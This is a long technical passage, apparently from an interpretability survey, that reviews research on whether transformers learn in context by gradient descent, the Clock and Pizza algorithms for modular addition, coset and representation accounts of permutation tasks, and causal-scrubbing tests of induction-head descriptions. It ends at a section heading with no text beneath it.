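The formula also shows how the trained layer differs from least squares, which replaces $\Gamma$ with the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the prompt. The layer uses a typical value for the spread of the inputs, stored in its weights, instead of measuring the spread in each prompt. The two methods give similar answers when the prompt is long and resembles the training data.

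### Prompts that separate algorithms

The points (1, 2) and (2, 4) show how a test can miss this difference. The average of $x^2$ over the two points is 2.5. Suppose training has set the step size to $1/2.5 = 0.4$ instead of 0.2. One gradient step then gives $w = 0.4 \times 5 = 2$, and the prediction at 3 is 6, the same as for least squares. Further steps change nothing, because the error is already zero. Other prompts that follow $y = 2x$ do separate the methods:

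| Examples in the prompt | One step | Five steps | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 2) | 2.4 | 5.5 | 6 |
| (2, 4), (4, 8) | 24 | 1,464 | 6 |

All the predictions are for $x = 3$. In the last row the inputs are twice as large, so a step size of 0.4 overshoots and each further step increases the error. If researchers tested a network only on prompts like the first row, they could not tell which of the three methods it used, no matter how many prompts they tried.

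Zhang and colleagues used this kind of change to show that their trained layer does not perform least squares. Multiplying all the inputs by $c$ multiplies the layer's answer by about $c^2$ relative to the correct one, which is the factor of 4 in the table. The layer also differs from least squares on very long prompts. For a single input with variance 1 and training prompts of 20 examples, $\Gamma = 1.1$, so the layer's answer approaches 91% of the correct one as the prompt grows.

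Training on prompts with differing variances does not fix the linear layer, because it still has to use one stored $\Gamma$ for all of them. In one case that Zhang and colleagues worked out, its average answer was a third of the correct one. Larger transformers of the GPT-2 type did better. When trained with a single variance, they failed on test inputs with four or nine times the usual variance. Training on varied inputs helped, but the transformers were still less accurate than least squares at nine times the usual variance. Their errors also jumped when a prompt was longer than any in training, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to position encodings that training had never adjusted.

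Some algorithms give the same answer on every prompt, so only evidence from inside the network can distinguish them. For example, an algorithm can solve a least-squares problem all at once, or it can add the examples one at a time and correct the solution after each, as in the ridge regression construction by Akyürek and colleagues. With exact arithmetic, the answers are identical. Gradient descent from zero, with a small enough step size, also converges to the least-squares solution, and to the one with the smallest weights if there are several.

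Akyürek and colleagues looked for such evidence with probes, small models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. The probes could recover the sum $\sum y_i x_i$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. That order fits an algorithm that computes the sum first and the weights later. But gradient descent and exact regression both use that sum, so finding it does not favour either. A probe can also read quantities that the network never uses.

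### From regression to language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the claim to pretrained language models by running the algebra in reverse. Gradient descent changes a weight matrix $W_0$ by adding products of error signals $e_i$ and inputs $x_i$. Applied to a new input $x$, the changed matrix gives

$$\Bigl(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Bigr)x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top x),$$

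and the last term is linear attention. Dai and colleagues removed the softmax from GPT's attention and interpreted attention to the examples as a temporary weight update, so that in-context learning would be a kind of implicit fine-tuning.

This rewriting works whatever the attention values are. If a head used $0.1\,y_i^2$ instead of $0.1\,y_i$ as its values, its output would still have the form of a weight update, but not of a gradient step on the squared error. The algebra therefore cannot show that a language model lowers any particular loss. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) also objects that practical transformers use softmax attention, not linear attention.

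Dai and colleagues supported the analogy with experiments on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six text classification tasks. They compared putting up to 32 examples in the prompt with fine-tuning the model's key and value matrices on the same examples in one pass. In-context learning corrected 86% of the errors that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one. This overlap is hard to interpret because in-context learning was usually much more accurate than fine-tuning. On one sentiment task, the smaller model scored 71% without examples, 74% after fine-tuning and 93% with examples in the prompt. In-context learning corrected 92% of the errors that fine-tuning corrected on that task, which is no more than its overall accuracy.

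They also measured how each method changed the outputs of the attention layers inside the models, relative to a run without examples, and computed the cosine similarity between the two changes. The similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The averages were 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about 0 for random changes.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) found in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that random changes were too weak a baseline. They calculated the same score for a model with random, untrained weights, which cannot do in-context learning. Without a rescaling step that Dai and colleagues had used, the trained and untrained models both averaged about 0.09 over five tasks. The trained model scored higher on a second score, for changes in attention patterns, with 0.22 compared with 0.15.

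The rescaling can make unrelated changes look similar. Let $z$ be the original output, with length 1, and separately add two random changes $r$ and $r'$, each of length $\sqrt3$, with all three vectors at right angles. Both new outputs have length 2, so rescaling them to length 1 halves them. Subtracting the original then leaves $(r - z)/2$ and $(r' - z)/2$. Because both contain $-z/2$, their cosine similarity is $1/4$, which is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported.

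Deutch and colleagues also raised a structural objection. In fine-tuning, the update to each layer depends on gradients that pass back through all the later layers, but when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. They designed a version of gradient descent with the same limit, and it raised the average output similarity from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. The objection applies to implicit fine-tuning of the whole model but not to the regression constructions, where the layers update a small linear model that needs no gradients from later layers.

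### Order sensitivity in a pretrained model

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the regression studies did not test whether language models learn in context by gradient descent. Those studies show that transformers with some weights perform gradient descent, usually after training on exactly the type of prompt used in the test. Language models are trained to predict ordinary text, and they learn in context without such specific training.

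One objection is that the construction uses a factor of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and fixed weights cannot match $N$ for every prompt. If each of the two example points appears twice, the sum for a linear head doubles and the prediction rises from 3 to 6, although the average loss and its gradient have not changed. Softmax attention could do the division, as it does when a head computes MAJORITY. Shen and colleagues also pointed out that the construction's query and key matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, whereas the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This objection is weak because the same computation in rotated coordinates would have few zeros.

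Shen and colleagues' strongest argument concerns the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch adds up the examples' contributions, so their order makes no difference, but language models are often sensitive to it. When the researchers gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from a news classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied, which rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent.

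When a model updates after each example, the result can depend on the order of the examples. For instance, given the conflicting points (1, 2) and (1, 4), a weight that starts at zero and moves halfway to each target in turn goes to 1 and then 2.5. In the opposite order, it goes to 2 and stays there. Shen and colleagues therefore also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which update in this way, and found that in-context learning was considerably more sensitive to order than either.

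They then compared the outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two orderings of the same prompt. Some of this gap may come from the fine-tuning, which made up to 200 passes over a handful of examples and probably overfitted. On the news task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. A single small gradient step, like the one in the regression construction, would change the model much less than this fine-tuning did.

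Shen and colleagues tested the claim that in-context learning equals gradient descent for any pretrained weights and any well-defined task, which they acknowledge may be too strong. The smaller model that a transformer supposedly updates could also be anywhere in its weights, and they could test only a few candidates, the value matrices of single layers. Their results are evidence against a general equivalence, but they don't rule out that a language model takes something like gradient steps on particular tasks.

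### Several mechanisms in one design

More recent work suggests that no single algorithm will explain in-context learning, even in small networks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences, each generated by one of $K$ ten-state Markov chains. The network could estimate the statistics from the sequence itself, which also works for new chains, or identify which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and use stored probabilities. Either method could rely on how often each state occurs or on how often one state follows another.

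| | Uses how often states occur | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from the sequence | Early in training | Later, with many chains |
| Identifies a stored chain | With few chains, as a passing stage | Later, with few chains |

All four strategies appeared, depending on the number of chains and the length of training. With intermediate numbers of chains, a network first learned to handle new chains and later lost this ability as it memorized the training set. A description of its algorithm that was accurate at one point in training could therefore be wrong at another.

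To find which parts of the networks were responsible, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured the effect on the predictions. The networks that estimated transitions used an induction head, a pair of attention layers that looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Those that memorized the transitions summarized the whole sequence to identify the chain, then used this summary to retrieve its probabilities. With a simplified model, the researchers showed that this second circuit can, in some designs, also make the best possible predictions for new chains, so two networks could generalize equally well by different steps.

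## Reverse-engineering networks that add modulo a prime

Researchers have gathered a great deal of evidence from inside small networks that add modulo a prime $p$, that is, find the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. These networks became the standard example of networks that people fully understand, partly because the task is so small. With $p = 113$ there are only $113^2 = 12{,}769$ pairs of inputs, so researchers can check an explanation on every one, though they still disagree about what to call the algorithm the networks learn.

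### The Clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs $(a, b)$ for $p = 113$. Its input was $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and it had four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 units. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

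Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds by rotation, much as a person adds hours by moving the hand of a clock. Later papers call this the Clock algorithm. It has three steps:

1. The embedding table turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$. Here $w = 2\pi k/p$, and the whole number $k$ is the frequency.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these numbers to get the angle of the sum:
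$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$
3. The output weights give each possible answer $c$ the score
$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$
which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

With $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, each step of 1 is a turn of 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle of 2. The score is 1 for the answer 2, 0.62 for 1 and 3, −0.22 for 0 and 4, and −0.90 for 5 and 6.

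One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but with a large prime the lead is tiny. For $p = 113$, the right answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores 0.998. To open a gap of 5 between the two logits, the network would have to multiply the scores by more than 3,000. Training includes weight decay, which works against this by steadily shrinking the weights.

Several frequencies solve the problem because each has a different runner-up. The table shows the scores for $p = 7$.

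| Distance from the right answer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 6 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 or 5 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grows from 0.38 with one frequency to 3.5 with three. Using more frequencies also widens the lead in the larger network, where an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35.

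### The evidence for rotation

Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. The embedding table had significant components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the MLP layer to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five. Along these directions, $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$ explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the MLP's activity.

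The second step of the algorithm needs products such as $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$. An attention head can compute them because it multiplies values by attention weights, and both depend on the input. In two of the four heads, the values and weights varied at a single shared frequency. The other two heads mainly made the embeddings larger.

The researchers also replaced 433 of the network's 512 MLP units with formulas, each using sines and cosines at a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%, so the formula adds slightly better than the full network. Four more runs with other random seeds used the same method, with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between runs.

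Knowing the frequencies let researchers follow the algorithm through training. The network memorized its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. The rotation part then grew until about pass 9,400, but the loss on unseen pairs stayed high. That loss fell suddenly in the next stage, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. For thousands of passes, the network contained both a lookup table and a partly built Clock, but the Clock was hard to detect from accuracy on unseen pairs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats grokking as a competition between these two kinds of circuit, and hypothesizes that no others matter for the loss in modular addition.

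Grokking also depends on the training setup. The networks did not generalize without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights, and they generalized immediately when training included at least 60% of the pairs.

### The Pizza

A small change to the network can produce a different algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value, using $p = 59$. With fixed weights, the attention layer can add the two inputs but cannot multiply them. Both networks learned the task perfectly and arranged their embeddings in circles.

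The network with fixed attention works with the midpoint between the two embeddings:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\Bigl(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Bigr)\Bigl(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Bigr).$$

All pairs with the same sum modulo the prime have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. Modulo 7, the line for the answer 2 is at 51.4°, with the midpoint of 0 and 2 on one side of the centre and the midpoint of 4 and 5 on the other. The lines for all the answers cut the circle into thin slices, so Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm the Pizza.

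The network still has to treat opposite slices alike and double the angle, from 51.4° to 102.9°. It does this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The final scores are approximately

$$\Bigl|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Bigr|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the length of the midpoint vector, which shrinks as the two inputs get closer to opposite sides of the circle. These are the scores of the right answer for four pairs that sum to 2 modulo 7, again with one frequency:

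| Pair | Difference | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 + 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 |

On a 12-hour clock face the signal can vanish. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite numbers still give a weak signal. Using several frequencies helps here too, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are often closer together on another.

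### Telling the two apart

Circular embeddings and a few strong frequencies are consistent with both algorithms, so Zhong and colleagues tested whether accuracy depended on $a-b$. They reduced each network's embeddings to one circle at a time. With one circle, the fixed-attention network was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. The ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on the difference, and it reached 100% with three circles.

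They also fitted both formulas to the fixed-attention network's logits, again one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the Clock formula 75%. Because the formulas share a factor, the Clock formula would explain about 81% of the variation even in the logits of a network that implemented the Pizza perfectly. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, the 75% could be mistaken for decent support for the Clock.

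Another test uses gradients. In a Pizza, the logits depend only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the same small change to either embedding has the same effect. In a Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the fixed-attention network scored 99% and the ordinary one 33%.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks that mixed learned and fixed attention in different proportions. The networks with circular embeddings were mostly Pizzas when the share of learned attention was low and mostly Clocks when it was high, with a sharp change between them. In wider networks, the change came at a higher share. The researchers suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. However, after several tries they also got a Pizza from a very wide transformer with ordinary attention.

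The two algorithms together cover only some of the networks. About 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the paper leaves their algorithms for later work. Nanda and colleagues had found a variation of the Clock in every network that generalized after training with weight decay, but they allowed loose fits. In one of these networks, the sum of cosines explained only 64% of the variation in the logits.

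### How training selects the frequencies

Neither account explains why one run learns frequencies 14 and 35 and another learns 2 and 9. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simpler network for $p = 23$, with 512 hidden units and no attention. Each unit has one input weight per number. It adds the weights for $a$ and $b$, applies ReLU, and passes the result to the logits. After training, each unit's weights formed a wave with a single frequency.

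A unit's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. Each frequency has a phase, or sideways shift, in the input weights and another in the output weights, and the two work together best when the output phase is twice the input phase. He et al. proved that the frequencies in a unit compete if the unit squares its input and starts with small weights. Frequencies that start out larger and closer to this phase alignment grow faster, and their growth accelerates as they get larger, so one with a small initial advantage comes to dominate the unit completely.

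They conclude that the random starting weights determine the final network, which is true of any training method with no randomness in its steps. The more useful result is that a unit's initial sizes and phases are enough to predict which frequency will dominate.

When He and colleagues held out a quarter of the pairs and added weight decay, a rough set of waves formed while the network was memorizing. Weight decay then removed the extra frequencies, and accuracy on the held-out pairs rose sharply.

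These networks share the Pizza's weakness. In the version with squared units, each frequency's signal shrinks by a factor of $\cos^2(w(a-b)/2)$. Adding up all 11 frequencies leaves false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$, half as tall as the true one. For 17 + 9 = 3 modulo 23, the false peaks are at 11 and 18. A Clock that used all 11 frequencies equally would have no false peaks, so a network's highest-scoring wrong answers are also a clue to its algorithm.

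### Whether the network discovered trigonometry

The network receives each number as a one-hot vector rather than as a quantity, so nothing in the input 17 indicates that it is next to 18. If the trainers replaced the 113 numbers with the names of 113 cities, the network's task would be the same. Descriptions of this work can therefore mislead when they suggest that a network given two numbers discovered trigonometry by itself.

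Waves are a natural choice for one-hot inputs because adding one-hot vectors modulo a prime is a convolution, an operation that slides one list along another. The Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication at each frequency, which suits a network built mostly from matrix products. The trained network stores positions for 113 points on a few circles. This is less than general trigonometry, since the network doesn't need to be able to find the sine of any other angle.

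*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds similar waves in an image-generating network that receives the numbers as pictures. In the setting the paper analyses, each number has a single fixed picture, so the picture is a label much like a one-hot vector.

The order in which an analyst lists the labels matters as well. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of Fourier transform. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 6:

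$$4 \times 5 = 3^4 \times 3^5 = 3^9 = 3^3 = 6.$$

Sorting the numbers by exponent doesn't change the weights, but it leaves only a few frequencies, and the analyst can then see that the network adds exponents.

### One template for Clock and Pizza

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem splits a sum modulo a composite number into sums modulo smaller numbers. For example, 11 + 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and of 4 when divided by 5. The only number from 0 to 14 with both remainders is 4, so 11 + 8 = 4 modulo 15. A set such as "all numbers with remainder 1 when divided by 3" is called a coset.

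A prime modulus cannot be split in this way. But a wave still groups numbers loosely, because a hidden unit responds to numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. These are groups for the sum 5 + 4 modulo 7:

| Frequency | Order around the circle | The answer and its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, **2**, 3 |
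| 2 | 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 | 5, **2**, 6 |
| 3 | 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2 | 4, **2**, 0 |

Only 2 belongs to all three groups. In a trained network, membership in a group is a matter of degree, so each frequency gives each possible answer a graded score, and the network outputs the answer with the highest total.

The researchers proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies modulo 113 give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer's total exceeds every other answer's by more than a tenth of the highest possible total. For a modulus of a million, 12 frequencies are enough. The number of frequencies in their trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. When they replaced hidden units with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, accuracy usually stayed at 100%, although the deeper layers of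 transformers needed a more complicated formula.

Networks with a single hidden layer and no embedding table do not fit the logarithmic rule. They learn about $p/2$ frequencies. He and colleagues' network, for example, learned all 11. Adding an embedding table or a second layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

They use "the same algorithm" to mean a shared template that leaves the details open. They compare it to breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level and which a programmer can write with a queue or a linked list. The Clock and the Pizza share a template because both use a few waves to pick out groups that contain the answer. They differ in how the network gets from the angles of $a$ and $b$ to the angle of their sum, which the template does not specify. The template therefore unifies Zhong and colleagues' findings without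 contradicting them.

### Matrices or cosets for permutations

Researchers disagree about similar questions for a related task, in which the network receives two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects and has to output the result of doing one after the other. Like the numbers modulo $p$, the 120 possible permutations form a group, a set whose elements combine in a consistent and reversible way.

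*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks solve such tasks with group representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. In modular addition the matrices are rotations with entries $\cos(wa)$ and $\pm\sin(wa)$, so the Clock algorithm is a special case. The proposed algorithm looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by the trace, or diagonal sum, of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is highest for the right answer.

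In the network the researchers studied most closely, the traces of two representations explained 85% of the variation in the logits. The embeddings used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly the number these two representations need. Removing the part of the MLP's activity that matched the larger representation's product matrix raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than guessing. Removing the parts that matched $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ separately made no difference.

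Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same design and reached a different conclusion. Almost every hidden unit's inputs took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. In one simple case, a unit tests whether the combined permutation moves an object from position 5 to position 1. The unit adds two numbers, both of which depend on an intermediate position:

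| Intermediate position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the first permutation moves position 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| If the second permutation moves this to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers sum to zero exactly when the two intermediate positions are the same, and in that case the object goes from 5 to 1. Running this test for all 25 pairs of start and end positions identifies the permutation.

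Under this account, only the difference between zero and nonzero matters, so reversing the signs of both numbers should not hurt accuracy, while reversing only one should greatly reduce it. Across 128 networks, accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with one reversed. ReLU also discards negative sums, so an absolute value should work better. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value cut the average loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$, although no network had trained with it.

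Stander and colleagues argue that we would not expect this improvement if the network were multiplying matrices. But a network doesn't have to use cosets to tolerate the change. When He and colleagues made the same replacement in their modular addition network, whose units follow smooth waves, accuracy stayed at 100%.

For the simple cosets in the example, the two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests. A permutation can be written as a five-by-five matrix with a 1 in row $j$ and column $i$ if it moves position $i$ to position $j$, and 0s elsewhere. These matrices form a representation of the group. Each coset test computes one entry of the product of two such matrices, and the trace counts how many objects $c$ and the true answer put in the same place. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between shared cosets and traces, which explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw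 traces in the logits.

The accounts differ on the step in between. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except for the one-dimensional representation that records whether a permutation is odd or even. The unit in the example gets its entry by checking whether two positions match. Many subgroups also involve several representations at once, so the accounts are not equivalent in general. McCracken and colleagues favor the coset account and conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group, but they have not tested groups between these two extremes.

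### How much detail a mechanism claim needs

Whether a claim about a network's mechanism is true depends on how finely it describes the algorithm's steps. "It combines waves of a few frequencies" is true of both the Clock and the Pizza algorithms. "It multiplies the two inputs' cosines" is true only of the Clock, and "it uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52" describes a single training run. A Fourier transform of the embeddings can support the first claim, but the second also needs a test such as checking for dependence on $a-b$.

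A broader claim covers more networks but predicts less about each one. If someone compresses an adding network by keeping only one circle of its embeddings, the approximate Chinese remainder account gives a reason to expect some loss of accuracy, because fewer groups narrow down the answer. Only the finer account, which distinguishes Pizzas from Clocks, shows which sums are at risk. In a Pizza, sums of numbers on nearly opposite sides of the remaining circle are at risk, while in a Clock the difference between the inputs does not affect the risk.

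## Replacing a network with its simplified description

Nanda and colleagues tested their account of how a network does modular addition partly by replacing most of the hidden units with formulas. The description then replaces part of the network's computation, so anything it leaves out shows up as extra error. Language models are harder to test this way, because descriptions of them are usually incomplete and nobody can run the models on every possible text. The result therefore depends on what researchers substitute for the parts the description leaves out, how they score the errors and which text they use.

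### The two-step induction mechanism

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer transformers without MLP layers. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mr. Dursley", and the model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The story now reaches "Mrs. D", "urs", and the model should predict "ley". Two heads in different layers produce this prediction:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token. The position of the earlier "ley" now also holds the information that "urs" came just before it.
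2. An induction head in the second layer compares the current "urs" with this added information at every earlier position. The match is strongest at the earlier "ley", so the head attends there and raises the logit of "ley".

In an idealized version, the residual stream at position $j$ after the first layer is $x_j + W_{\text{prev}}\,x_{j-1}$, where $W_{\text{prev}}$ is the OV matrix of the previous-token head. The induction head's attention score is then

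$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,\bigl(x_j + W_{\text{prev}}\,x_{j-1}\bigr).$$

If the second term is large whenever the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. A one-layer transformer lacks this term because the term depends on information written by an earlier layer. The rule works for any repeated token, whereas skip-trigrams need separate table entries for each phrase.

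These steps are hard to trace through the weights of larger models, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, an induction head raises the model's predicted probability for the token that followed the current one last time. The term can therefore refer to a mechanism in a small model but only to a behavior in a large one. Olsson and colleagues also proposed that these heads match similar tokens, such as a word and its translation, and that they account for most in-context learning in large models. They rated their evidence for the claim about in-context learning as strong in small attention-only models but only correlational in large ones.

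### Causal scrubbing

The AI safety organization Redwood Research developed a general test for descriptions like this one. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, turns a description into a large set of swaps that should make no difference if the description is right. The researchers draw the network's computation as a diagram, draw the proposed algorithm as a simpler diagram, and state which part of the network corresponds to each step. If a part computes only whether a number is greater than 3, for instance, its activation for 5 should serve as well as its activation for 7. The test then runs as follows:

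1. Pick a reference input at random and note its correct answer.
2. Start at the network's output and work backwards. For each part that matters according to the hypothesis, pick another random input on which the corresponding step of the algorithm has the same result.
3. For parts that do not matter according to the hypothesis, use activations from any random input.
4. Continue back to the inputs, so that different paths through the network carry different inputs. Run this patchwork and compare its output with the correct answer for the reference input.
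5. Repeat many times and average the loss.

The usual score is the share of loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{network}}},$$

where $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ comes from comparing the network's outputs with the correct answers for unrelated inputs. A score of 100% means that the swaps left the average loss unchanged.

A small example makes the score concrete. Let each input be two whole numbers from 0 to 7, and let the network answer "yes" if at least one of them is greater than 3. Part A of the network checks the first number and part B the second. If the reference input is (5, 6), the correct hypothesis allows A's activation to come from (7, 0) and B's from (1, 4), and the answer is still "yes". With the error rate as the loss, four hypotheses score as follows:

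| Hypothesis | Error rate after the swaps | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A and B each check for a number greater than 3 | 0% | 100% |
| A and B each check for a number greater than 4 | 18% | 52% |
| Only A matters | 25% | 33% |
| Nothing matters | 37.5% | 0% |

Under the hypothesis that only A matters, B's activation comes from a random input. This is harmless when the first number is greater than 3, because the answer is "yes" anyway. In the other half of cases, the random activation is wrong half the time, so the overall error rate is 25%. The hypothesis with the wrong cutoff treats 4 as interchangeable with 0 for both numbers, and this mistake lowers the score by nearly half.

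A simpler way to test whether a part matters is to set its output to zero or to its average, as Gibson and colleagues did with connections in their networks. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* argues that this can mislead. A network trained with parts randomly switched off might normally use one part but switch to a spare when that part's output is zero. Setting the output to zero then activates the spare, so the part looks irrelevant. Replacing the output with the part's output on a different input doesn't activate the spare, but it passes on the wrong information, so the network's performance drops.

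### The textbook description of induction

Redwood Research applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads in each layer. Two heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads, and one in the first layer attended mostly to the previous token. The test passages ended in tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss on these passages was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different, random passage. The researchers used this difference of 0.053 as their scale, on which 0% means the induction heads contribute nothing.

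In the textbook description of an induction head, what the head copies depends only on the token it attends to, what it searches for depends only on the current token, and what it compares this with comes only from the previous-token head. Tested one at a time, these three claims recovered 90%, 51% and 79% of the loss. Tested together, they recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

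The researchers then made the description more general in several steps:

| Addition to the description | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| None (the textbook version) | 35% |
| What all first-layer heads typically copy from the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Matching on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Three first-layer heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| Special cases for the previous-token head | 89% |

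The largest gain came from the first addition. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so by the second layer a token's vector differs from its embedding in a predictable way, and the induction heads appear to rely on this. Matching on three tokens helps because two repeated tokens are better evidence than one. In "Mrs. Durs", for example, both "D" and "urs" repeat the earlier name. The three heads in the next row often attend to every copy of the current token, but all copies have the same embedding, so the result is nearly the same as attending to the current token alone. One special case is the apostrophe. In "I've", the previous-token head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I".

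Even the 89% version mainly lists which information reaches the induction heads. It does not give a readable rule for how they combine the last three tokens, so it is more accurate than the textbook version partly because it specifies less.

Chris Olah, a co-author of both papers on induction heads, replied that richer matching was not surprising. Elhage and colleagues had presented the two-step circuit as the minimal way to build an induction head and had also shown a version that matches more tokens. The Redwood team asked some of the authors to guess how much loss the textbook description would recover, and their guesses were roughly right.

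Olah did admit an error about the particular model in the earlier paper. A bug in his code for measuring how strongly heads combine had led him and his coauthors to believe that the model's induction head used only the simplest form of matching. The general idea of an induction head does not depend on that measurement, but the claim about how this trained network implemented one did. A replacement test examines claims of this latter kind.

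### When a constant guess scores higher

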